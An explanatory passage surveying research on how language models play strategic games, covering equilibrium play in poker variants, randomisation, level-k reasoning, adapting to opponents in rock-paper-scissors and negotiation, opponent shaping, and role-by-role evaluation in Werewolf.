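Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, 26 of them exactly, and had ten models play both seats against the equilibrium. Playing both seats cancels any advantage one seat has, so the best any player can do against an equilibrium in the long run is break even. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28), while the three weakest models lost an average of 0.88.

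Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent doesn't show that a model plays an equilibrium strategy itself. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy, including always playing paper, breaks even on average against uniformly random play. An equilibrium opponent gains from some mistakes, such as folding a poker hand when the player should call, but it doesn't adapt to exploit a predictable player.

Shadarevian and colleagues scored individual decisions from the tournament by their regret, the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best action if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret. On the hardest third of the games, the figure was 93% for the frontier models as a group and 69% for the weakest models.

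The models rarely randomised, though. Shadarevian and colleagues took situations in which the equilibrium mixes two or more actions and gave each model the identical prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. It could still score near-perfectly because the actions an equilibrium mixes must all be worth the same against that equilibrium. A model that always picks one of them therefore has zero regret, but may still be easy to predict. If the rest of a model's play followed the equilibrium, a perfect opponent could exploit this predictability to gain only about 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the frontier models on average and 0.13 against the weakest.

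In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a lopsided version of matching pennies. One player chooses Top or Bottom, and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and the second wants to avoid a match. In equilibrium, the first player picks Top exactly half the time, even when a larger prize for matching on Top makes it look more attractive. Any other split would give the second player, whose prizes haven't changed, a better side to choose. The larger prize instead leads the second player to pick Left less often.

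With the largest prize, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they could reason first. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 96% of people also chose Top. Many of the models chose it even though they could work out the correct answer. In all 16 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action. Another test had no game and asked the models to choose each letter with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely letter every time.

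A random-number tool nearly eliminated the errors in the letter task, but some models often did not use it in the game. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a model's choices could earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. This weakness matters more in practice than a single match would suggest, because someone who faces many copies of the same widely used model has a record of its choices to study.

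### Why an equilibrium works like an answer key

Regret scores have the form s(x, a) from the previous section, where x is the situation and a is the action. Shadarevian and colleagues computed the answer key from the rules of each game, so it stays the same whichever model is the opponent. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses a static benchmark about games, with no opponent. The model receives a table of payoffs, writes down a strategy for each side and gets a score between 0 and 1 for how close the pair comes to an equilibrium.

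An answer key of this kind gives more detail than a final result. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out in *Instrumenting Failure* that bad decisions still win some hands. They scored every decision that three small models made in five simple games. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation. In 10 of those, the model always took the same action. A player who does that could still win quite a few chips from an opponent who folds too much.

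The answer key also brings back the problem of a maximum score, which games were meant to avoid. A model that makes 99.1% of its decisions without regret has almost reached that maximum. The generator can produce larger games, but most of the 23 games that Shadarevian and colleagues left unsolved are too big to solve on one machine. These oversized games include the ones that separate the models most, and models can be ranked on them only by playing against each other.

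The equilibrium still depends on what the opponent wants, although Wright and Leyton-Brown pointed out that in a zero-sum game a player can find it with a rule that uses only the player's own payoffs. The model doesn't need any view about how this particular opponent plays.

### What equilibrium play gives up

Equilibrium strategies in poker are less passive than uniform play in rock-paper-scissors because they profit automatically when an opponent makes certain errors, but they don't adjust to an opponent's habits. According to Carnegie Mellon University, every program that had become superhuman at a two-player game had approximated an equilibrium strategy.

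A very small game from Shadarevian and colleagues' set shows what a player can lose this way. It uses three cards, J, Q and K, and the rules reveal who holds the Q, so the other player must have J or K. In equilibrium, that other player bets for value with K and bluffs with J 9/13 of the time. About 41% of bets are then bluffs, and the player with the Q does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed with J against Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama called with the Q every time, so each bluff lost six chips.

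Calling and folding are worth the same against the full equilibrium strategy, so the extra chips that K wins from an opponent who always calls make up for the failed bluffs. The equilibrium player still gets the value of the game, but a player who knew that this opponent always calls would stop bluffing and keep the extra chips. GPT-5.4 derived the same equilibrium and folded its Qs, which was right against a field that almost never bluffed.

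*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a player gives up by sticking to the equilibrium against six playing styles per game, including one that calls too much and one that is recklessly aggressive. A near-equilibrium program averaged 0.91 a game in Leduc poker, 0.37 in Liar's Dice and 1.08 in Goofspiel, a bidding game. The paper's own agent, a language model that starts from the equilibrium and adapts to its opponent, averaged 1.14, 0.49 and 2.74. Each average covers only 360 games, so luck could explain the two smaller gaps, but probably not the one in Goofspiel. When the two played each other, the near-equilibrium program came out slightly ahead in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel and behind in Leduc poker.

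A program may be able to exploit weak opponents while keeping some of the safety of equilibrium play. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak players. It learned to exploit weak play, including by opponents unlike those in its training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. The latter result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit anyone. An opponent that pretended to be weak and then changed its play would be more dangerous to such a program.

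### Where the guarantee ends

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium still exists in every finite game, but playing one's own part of it guarantees much less.

For the two friends in the previous section, meeting at either café is an equilibrium. Suppose each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing each other. If both head for their own favourite, each is playing an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0. They have to settle on the same equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which. This problem can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

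Bargaining has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose two people each write down how much of $10 they want, and get it only if their demands add up to no more than $10. Any two demands that add up to exactly $10 form an equilibrium. Demanding $7 is the best reply to someone who demands $3, but earns nothing against someone who demands $5. In Game Arena's bargaining game, either player can refuse every offer, which leaves both with 0, and no deal is worth less than 0. Every strategy therefore has a worst case of 0, so a player can't choose between strategies by comparing what they guarantee. Exploitability isn't much help either, because an opponent who minimised the player's payoff would give up their own.

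The guarantee does not hold with three or more players, even in a zero-sum game. Facebook AI gives the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If players choose their points from different arrangements, one may pick 12 o'clock and end up next to another who picked 1 o'clock.

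Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, ran into this with a much more complicated game. In Diplomacy, players command armies on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same moment, and in the no-press version they can't talk. The researchers trained a program called DORA purely by having it play itself and look for equilibria. In a two-player version it beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. (It was still a long way from an exact equilibrium, since another program trained only to beat it won about 90% of the time.)

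In the full seven-player game, equally good players would score 14.3% each. One copy of DORA scored 11% against six copies of an earlier program trained on human games, while one copy of the earlier program scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Even two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training did badly against each other, scoring between 3 and 8%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain these results by players' need for temporary allies. An attack often works only if one player's order to support it matches another player's order to advance. Groups that learn separately settle on different conventions, so a program that follows its own group's conventions perfectly is of little use as an ally to players from another group.

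Finding an equilibrium is also harder outside two-player zero-sum games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that algorithms can solve two-player zero-sum games in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this for games that are not zero-sum or have more players.

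Equilibrium play can still succeed in games where it carries no guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) reports an agent that beat a variety of realistic opponents by following an exact equilibrium strategy. Whether that works in a given game depends on what the other players do, so step 3 still holds for these games.

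## Predicting an opponent and adapting to one

A player who can't rely on an equilibrium, or who wants to earn more than it guarantees, needs to predict what the other players will do. Before play starts, the player has to base that prediction on how people or models in their position usually choose. Once play starts, the player can also watch what they do and adjust. A model might be good at one of these skills and bad at the other, and a benchmark of single short games can test only prediction before play.

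### The two-thirds game

Suppose each person in a large group secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. People who ignore the others might pick any number, so their average should be about 50. Someone who expects this should pick two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because at any higher average someone could gain by picking a lower number.

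Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-k player gives the best response to players at level k − 1. In the two-thirds game, the level-k answer is 50 × (2/3)^k.

Picking 0 usually loses. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the average first guess was about 37, so the target was between 24 and 25. The level-2 answer came close, but a player who thought five steps ahead would have guessed 6.6 and done worse than a player who thought only one step ahead.

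A level-k player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. In the usual version, the share of players at level l is proportional to λ^l / l!, a Poisson distribution whose average is λ. If λ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the level-2 player picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player picks 23.9, compared with 14.8 in the level-k model. Extra steps of reasoning make little difference in the cognitive hierarchy model because the player still expects most people to have taken only one or two.

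To do well in this game, a player must therefore be able to work through the steps and judge correctly how many steps other people will take. A strong reasoner who assumes that everyone else is equally strong will pick 0 and lose.

When only two players try to guess two-thirds of the average, the lower guess is always closer, so picking 0 can never lose. A benchmark that had two models play each other at this game would test whether they noticed this, without requiring them to predict each other's guesses.

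### Fitting levels to language models

CHBench, whose coin-tossing example came up earlier, tries to measure how many steps a model takes. For each of its 15 small games, Liu and colleagues worked out what a player at each level from 0 to 3 would do. They then looked for the mixture of levels that best explained each model's choices, once with the level-k model and once with the Poisson version. The table gives each model's average level, first when the prompt left out earlier rounds and then when it included all of them.

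| Model | Level-k, no history | Level-k, full history | Poisson, no history | Poisson, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 1.14 |

All six models averaged roughly one step of reasoning. They are now old, and newer ones may well go further. The ranking also depends on which theory of depth the researchers fit, which is a more lasting problem. With full history, Llama ranks first under level-k and last under the Poisson version, although both were fitted to the same choices.

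A fitted level can also reflect something other than depth of reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to any move, so every level above 0 defects. A model that cooperates because it prefers to will look like a random or careless player, even if it predicted its opponent perfectly. This may explain why the estimated level fell for five of the six models when each could first discuss the game with another copy of itself acting as an adviser. GPT-4o dropped from 1.10 to 0.60 under level-k. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were too ready to accept cooperative suggestions.

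Each model's level hardly varied from one opponent to another, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their measure is robust. But in the two-thirds game, a good player should go one step further than the others, so the right level depends on the group. A model that always reasons one step ahead would get a very stable score on CHBench but lose to anyone who reasons two steps ahead. However, the models were given no history, so they could not tell their opponents apart.

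### Telling a model what its opponent will do

Predicting an opponent and choosing the best reply are separate steps, and a model can fail at either. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an early case of this from tests of GPT-4 and other models of the time. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but worse in a repeated game in which two friends choose between cafés. When the other player alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It could predict the alternation when asked, but it did not use that ability to choose until the prompt told it to make a prediction first. It then began to alternate too.

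GENSTRAT, the set of newly generated betting games from the previous section, includes a more systematic test. Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete strategies, as computer programs, for both seats of 20 games. Other models then played against these programs. In one condition, the prompt fully described the program's strategy in words. In the other, the models played against the same programs on the same deals, but the prompt gave no information about the programs.

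When the prompt gives the opponent's strategy, the model only has to predict the cards and any random choices. In the notation used earlier, it knows q and has to find the a that maximizes U(a, q). That can be hard, but it is a single-agent problem, like Robinson Crusoe's, and a static benchmark could test it just as well.

Knowing the strategy was worth an average of 0.72 chips a game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program, and scored play from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

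| Model | Told the strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When told the opponent's strategy, all three frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02, so they could compute an almost perfect response to a known opponent. Scores can exceed 1 through lucky deals. Llama did no better in these games when told the strategy, which suggests that it had trouble with the calculation itself. The intervals are wide (0.82 to 1.28 for GPT-5.4 when told the strategy and 0.70 to 0.90 when not), so the result for all 20 games is stronger evidence that the information helped.

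In a single deal, a model sees only a few bets, which reveal very little about how a program plays. Even an ideal reasoner would have had to rely mostly on general expectations, so the drop from about 1 to 0.81 or 0.71 is not good evidence that the models failed to work out the opponent's strategy. The drop shows how much the missing information would have helped, and therefore how much a good observer might regain over a longer match. Shadarevian and colleagues didn't test whether models could regain it.

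A model's rating from the main tournament, where it played other language models, also predicted its winnings against the programs. Each extra chip of rating went with an extra 1.10 chips a game when the model knew the program's strategy and 0.92 when it didn't, a difference well within chance. The programs follow fixed instructions and don't reason about their opponents, so most of what the rating measures probably doesn't depend on having an opponent who reasons.

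The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for how much it dealt with private information, future play and the opponent. They also used simulations to measure how much each of these matters in each game. Reasoning about private information was associated with higher winnings in the games where it matters most, as was planning in the games where later play matters most. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings, even in games where the best action depends heavily on who the opponent is. The models did reason about their opponents slightly more in those games, so they seem to have noticed when it was relevant. The strongest models also outperformed the weakest by less in those games.

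These are correlations, and written reasoning may not show everything that affects a model's choice. GENSTRAT also uses single deals, so a player can't gain much by thinking hard about the habits of an opponent it has only just met. The finding is therefore better evidence about GENSTRAT's format than about whether opponent modelling is useful in general.

### Three hundred rounds against the same opponent

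Rock-paper-scissors makes it easy to give a player far more evidence. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models over games of 300 rounds. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 simple bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B then played 20 games each against every bot, or 90,000 rounds per model.

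Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest one cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Another plays whatever would have beaten the player's last move, and the most complicated one chooses its next move based on the last result and how it last changed its move. A player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds, while one who moves at random wins a third.

The other eight bots adapt by counting patterns in the player's moves, predicting the next move and always playing the one that beats it. Suppose the player has usually followed rock with paper. After the player's next rock, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player should play rock again. Each time the player does this, the bot's counts change, and eventually it will predict rock after rock. To keep winning, the player has to keep track of how the bot's predictions change.

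People and all the models did much better than chance against the simpler fixed rules. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, though less often than a player who knew the rules would have. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed rule. People and GPT OSS 120B were also close to chance against the next two most complicated rules, while the three stronger models did better.

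The stronger models' main advantage over people was that they found the patterns sooner, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, by contrast, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that it couldn't make good use of the growing record of past rounds.

All players won less often against the adaptive bots. Against the two hardest bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than one third of the time, which is worse than choosing at random and means that the bots were exploiting them. The three stronger models won only slightly more often than random play would.

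Some of the models' advantage over people may come from having a complete written record of the game so far, which they received before every move. People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. The models' prompt also told them to consider the opponent's strategy.

The models' progress over a few years is clearer. Wang and colleagues compare their results with those of Fan and colleagues (2024), who used a similar ten-round game. In that study, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 showed some ability to model its opponent but was still worse than people.

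### Recovering a player's model of the opponent

Win rates don't show how a player finds a pattern, so Wang and colleagues tried to infer the method from the player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises short programs. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the game so far, and AlphaEvolve favoured programs that predicted well and were easy to understand. For each kind of player, they then picked the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best.

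The chosen programs all have two parts. One part learns which moves have done well. In the programs for people and the three stronger models, it keeps a separate record for each combination of the two players' previous moves, so it can learn, for example, that scissors tends to win after both have played rock. This part doesn't predict the opponent's moves. It resembles the learning rules mentioned earlier, which can adapt to an opponent using only the player's own payoffs.

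The other part predicts the opponent's next move, and here the programs differ:

| Player | What the opponent model counts | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | What the opponent plays after each of its moves | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | What the opponent plays after each pair of its moves | 27 |

The bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors shows why the number of counts matters. It plays each move a third of the time, so it looks random if you only count how often it plays each one. Keeping nine counts, one for each pair of consecutive moves, shows that paper nearly always follows rock. People can still beat this bot because the part that learns from payoffs eventually picks up the same pattern, but only through wins and losses.

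None of the programs allows for an opponent that is modelling the player. They count the opponent's past moves and respond to them, so every player is level 1, including the strongest models. The adaptive bots are also level 1, and beating them consistently takes a level-2 player, which fits the poor results against them. The training method of He and colleagues, which has models write down what the opponent expects of them, was meant to teach the step these programs lack.

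The reconstruction gives this conclusion only limited support. The selection favours simple programs, so a more complicated one that reasoned about the opponent's view of the player would be selected only if it predicted noticeably better. The programs also leave much of the players' behaviour unexplained. The one for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. A single program describes all the human participants, so it would not reveal a few who thought further ahead. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose.

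It is also unclear how much of this needed a game. An earlier critic could describe the bots with fixed rules as noise. A static test could check whether a model finds patterns in their moves by showing it the record of 299 rounds, asking what the bot will do next, and marking the answer against the bot's rule. In the game, the model must also act on the pattern, and against the adaptive bots its own moves change what there is to predict. Even the best models gained very little against the adaptive bots.

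### Starting from equilibrium

Responding fully to a guess about an opponent, like always playing paper in the earlier example, is risky if the guess is wrong. SAGE, the language-model agent that Chen and colleagues tested against six playing styles, limits this risk by starting from a near-equilibrium strategy.

Before each decision, a program gives the model the equilibrium probabilities for its situation. The model also gets an estimate of which of the six styles the opponent is using. At the start, all six are equally likely. After each game, SAGE updates one estimate based on everything so far and another based on the last ten games, and combines them:

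b(z) = 0.85 × b_all(z) + 0.15 × b_recent(z),

where z is a style. Finally, the model may see a few suggestions, drawn from similar situations in earlier games, about possibilities that it overlooked. It then decides for itself how far to depart from the equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The figures are the resulting losses in average payoff per game.

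| Part removed | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Estimate of the opponent's style | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Suggestions from earlier games | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Knowing the opponent mattered most in Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes and every bid becomes public. SAGE identified all six styles within the first ten games. In the other two games, the equilibrium strategy contributed more. The evidence in Liar's Dice was noisier, and SAGE misidentified two of the styles. In Leduc poker, it tended to mistake a reckless player for a loose and aggressive one, which did little harm because similar replies work against both.

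The model can read too much into this evidence. In one hand of Leduc poker, SAGE held a jack with a king on the table, where the equilibrium strategy checks 99.3% of the time. The estimate gave a 17.6% chance that the opponent was a very cautious player who folds too often, barely above the 16.7% that each of the six styles would get if all were equally likely. The model still named this as the opponent's top style, bet four chips as a bluff and won the hand. The bluff may have been a good idea, but the estimate gave little reason for it.

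Without this kind of support, the models' predictions were erratic. Chen and colleagues report that when a model reasoned freely about the same situation several times, its estimate of how likely the opponent was to make a particular move could range from 10% to 90%.

The test also gives SAGE an advantage it wouldn't normally have, because it plays against the same six styles it considers. Its beliefs therefore contain the "grain of truth" that, as explained earlier, is hard to guarantee when opponents reason too. Its matches against ten other game-playing agents, most of them based on language models, are a fairer test because those agents don't have to fit any of the six styles. SAGE came out ahead of five of them in Leduc poker, five in Liar's Dice (with three ties) and eight in Goofspiel. Each result covers only 60 games.

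### When the opponent changes

When an opponent switches styles partway through, old evidence becomes misleading. A player who discounts old evidence quickly will notice the switch sooner, but will also react more to chance. SAGE's formula gives most of the weight to the long record. Suppose the full record gives the old style a probability of 70%, but the last ten games have reduced it to 5%. The combined estimate is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 60%, so SAGE would still rate the old style as more likely than not.

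Chen and colleagues tested this with 40-game matches in which the opponent changed style at the 20th game. The table gives total payoffs before and after the change. The second column is for a version of SAGE that doesn't analyze recent games separately.

| Game and change of style | SAGE | SAGE, no recent estimate | Near-equilibrium program | Model without SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker: selective and aggressive, then calls too much | +4, +19 | −24, +17 | −5, +15 | −13, +17 |
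| Liar's Dice: bluffs often, then conservative | +10, +24 | +16, +10 | +18, +24 | +6, −4 |
| Goofspiel: greedy, then conservative | +62, +236 | +11, +46 | +15, +92 | +13, +139 |

SAGE had a clear advantage only in Goofspiel. In Leduc poker, all four players won between 15 and 19 chips after the change, which is no real difference. In Liar's Dice, the near-equilibrium program, which does not adapt, did as well as SAGE after the change and better overall.

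The evidence that SAGE adapted is that it gained much more than the others did from the same change of opponent. A rise in winnings alone isn't enough, because the new opponent was easier to beat. In Goofspiel, even the near-equilibrium program won six times as much from the conservative player as from the greedy one. The version without the recent estimate won only 46 points, less than the model with no help, which suggests that outdated information about an opponent can be worse than none.

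### Repeated negotiation

The possible moves in these games are few enough to count, but negotiators can say anything, so the same offer in the same words may never come up twice. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn about an opponent in negotiation. In one of its games, a seller has an item that costs 43 to make and a buyer can spend up to 63. Neither knows the other's figure. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have to agree on how to split the surplus of 20.

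Liu and colleagues prove that no way of bargaining in their games is best against every opponent. They also show this in practice with seven prompts that told a model to be, for example, cunning, fair-minded or desperate. The prompt that earned the most depended on the opponent's prompt.

Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash then negotiated 20 times in a row, with the record of all earlier negotiations in the prompt. For most of the 49 pairs of prompts, a model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five, so it made little use of the plentiful evidence about its opponent.

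Liu and colleagues base their method on fictitious play, an old procedure for learning in repeated games. The player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and chooses the best response to that. If the opponent has played b in k of the previous t − 1 rounds, the player expects b with probability k/(t − 1). This is level-1 reasoning, because the player assumes that the opponent isn't reacting to it. Yet if the player adds some random variation to its choices, its total shortfall after T rounds, compared with the best single strategy in hindsight, grows no faster than √T on average. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the opponent keeps changing. The best single strategy may be a low standard against such an opponent, but the result shows that a player can do reasonably well with a wrong model of the opponent.

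In the conversational version of this idea, a separate language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part. The negotiating model generates five possible messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation against this stand-in for each one, and chooses the message with the best result.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ones, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as the negotiating model. It had the highest average in 11 of 12 comparisons across both games and both roles, though some of the leads were small. Letting the model think for longer before answering was much less reliable, and did worse than the same model without the extra thinking in four of eight comparisons. Having one model simulate the opponent's replies within its own reasoning also usually worked less well than running a separate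 simulation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from learning the seller's cost, since a buyer who knows the cost is 43 can offer 44 from then on. They drew a new cost for every negotiation, and their method still did well. The stand-in also got better at identifying which of the five options would work best against the real opponent as the record grew. So the models could learn useful things about how an opponent behaves, but they did this much more reliably when a procedure required it.

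### Steering an opponent who learns

A player can also influence an opponent who adapts. A player who understands how the opponent learns may accept a worse result now to teach the opponent a habit that benefits the player later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to do this. Both players learned by reinforcement learning. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds, to score higher in the next 20. The other player, called the shaper, updated only after five such blocks and aimed for the highest total score, so it could learn how its own play changed the opponent over time.

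When two ordinary learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point a round. The shaper instead led its opponent into a pattern it could exploit. It did the same in matching pennies, although an opponent that kept choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability would have given it nothing to exploit. In games where both players gain by cooperating, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that shaping could increase cooperation.

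The shaper had to be trained to steer its opponents, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models do this. But it does show that adapting carries a risk, because an agent such as SAGE moves away from equilibrium based on how its opponent has played, and an opponent who knows this can choose moves to influence it.

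## Games with talk, bluffing and several players

The small model that learned to steer its opponent did so only through its moves. In many games players can also talk, and they can send messages without penalty, though the messages may be false.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a good player can ignore everything the opponent says. If believing a message helped the listener, it would hurt the speaker, who would then have no reason to send it. Talk matters when players share some interest, or when there are three or more players and some can gain together at another's expense.

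In one three-player version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses separately whether to cooperate with each of the others, and the highest total wins. If two players agree to cooperate with each other and defect against the third, and both keep the agreement, they will beat the third player whatever the third does. With the payoffs used earlier, each of the two gets 3 points a round from the other and at least 1 from the third player, for a total of at least 4, while the third player gets at most 2. Which two pair up depends on what the players say to each other, and either partner can win alone by breaking the agreement in the last round.

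### How a true statement can do harm

Werewolf, the party game in Game Arena, consists almost entirely of talk. In the version that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use, two werewolves play against a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. Each night the Seer learns one player's role, the Doctor protects someone, and the werewolves choose a victim. Each day ends with a vote on whom to exile. All players learn the role of anyone who dies or is exiled. The werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

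Suppose five players are left: the werewolves Will and Wanda, the Seer Sara, and two Villagers. If the group exiles anyone but a werewolf, two werewolves and two other players will remain, and the werewolves will win at once. Sara learned last night that Will is a werewolf. She now tells the group this and reveals that she is the Seer.

If nobody else has claimed to be the Seer, the Villagers will probably believe Sara, and Will loses the vote three to two. But suppose Wanda claimed to be the Seer two days ago and has since vouched for several players who turned out to be innocent when they died. A werewolf can do this easily because she knows who the werewolves are. There is only one Seer, so the Villagers now think Sara is lying, and she loses the vote four to one. The game then reveals that she was telling the truth, but the werewolves have already won. If she had kept quiet, each Villager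 would still have had three suspects, including Will.

Sara's words and knowledge are the same in both cases. What differs is how likely the Villagers thought it was that she was the Seer before she spoke. If nobody has claimed the role, a Villager sees four other players, of whom one is the Seer and two are werewolves. Suppose the real Seer would certainly speak up now, the other Villager would not lie, and a werewolf would make the same claim with probability w. The probability that Sara is telling the truth is then

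(1/4) / (1/4 + w/2) = 1 / (1 + 2w).

If werewolves falsely claim to be the Seer 10% of the time, Sara's claim is 83% likely to be true. If they always do, it is 33% likely to be true. So the Villagers have to estimate how often a werewolf would tell this lie, and a werewolf has to estimate how often the Villagers would believe it. If the Villagers are already nearly certain that Wanda is the Seer, they give Sara almost no chance of being the Seer, and her claim hardly raises it.

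A speaker also has to consider each listener separately, because a claim that convinces one player may make another suspicious. In an eight-player game, each player has an opinion of the other seven, which makes 56 opinions in all. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium for such a game too hard to compute. Without one, individual statements have no answer key like the one GENSTRAT used for bets.

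### Werewolf in Game Arena

Under the usual rules of Werewolf, the village has a simple and effective strategy in which the Seer announces their role immediately and the Doctor protects them every night. A Seer could do well by following it, without considering what anyone believed. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight roles in 500 games under these rules, the village won 73% of them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row or protecting themselves, made tied votes harmless, and rotated who speaks and votes first. The village's win rate fell to 57%.

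Eight models then played 31,472 games. A model's raw win rate depends partly on the roles it gets. If the village wins 57% of the time, a model that happens to be a werewolf in 35% of its games instead of the expected 25% will have a win rate about 1.4 percentage points lower. This effect shrinks as the number of games grows. But a win also depends on the whole team, and an overall win rate doesn't show which roles a model plays well.

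The benchmark's game-theoretic evaluation therefore compares models role by role. Let v(m, r) be the share of games that model m wins in role r. In that role, model A's advantage over model B is

v(A, r) − v(B, r).

If werewolves generally win less often than villagers, this affects both terms and cancels out. To decide how much each role should count, the method sets up a second game based on the results. Two players each choose a model and try to get the higher win rate, while a third chooses the role and tries to make the gap between them as large as possible. A role that all models play about equally well therefore gets little weight. The method also discounts gaps that could easily be noise, and it picks the solution that spreads the weight over as many models and roles as possible, so that the ratings don't depend on a single role. A model's rating is its advantage averaged over the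 opponents and roles in that solution, and it can be split into a contribution from each role.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and Gemini 3 Flash Preview second. GPT-5 mini came last, with a negative contribution from every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were weak specifically as the Seer, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute to trouble sharing private information without attracting suspicion. This is Sara's problem, but a Seer can also fail by investigating the wrong people or by revealing their role too early and dying that night, and we can't tell from the win rates which explanation is right.

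An ordinary Elo rating and two methods from voting theory put all eight models in the same order, so splitting the results by role helped to diagnose weaknesses here but did not change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead was also very even across the four roles. Substituting it for any other model improved the team in every role, which is consistent with general strength rather than a particular talent for lying or catching liars.

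The models' votes add little information, because every model picked out werewolves with a precision of about 0.65 and nearly all votes went to the player whom the group exiled. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that capable models settle on a target during the discussion, and that a player may vote against its own private conclusion to avoid standing out. Votes are therefore a poor guide to what the players believe.

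### Blood on the Clocktower

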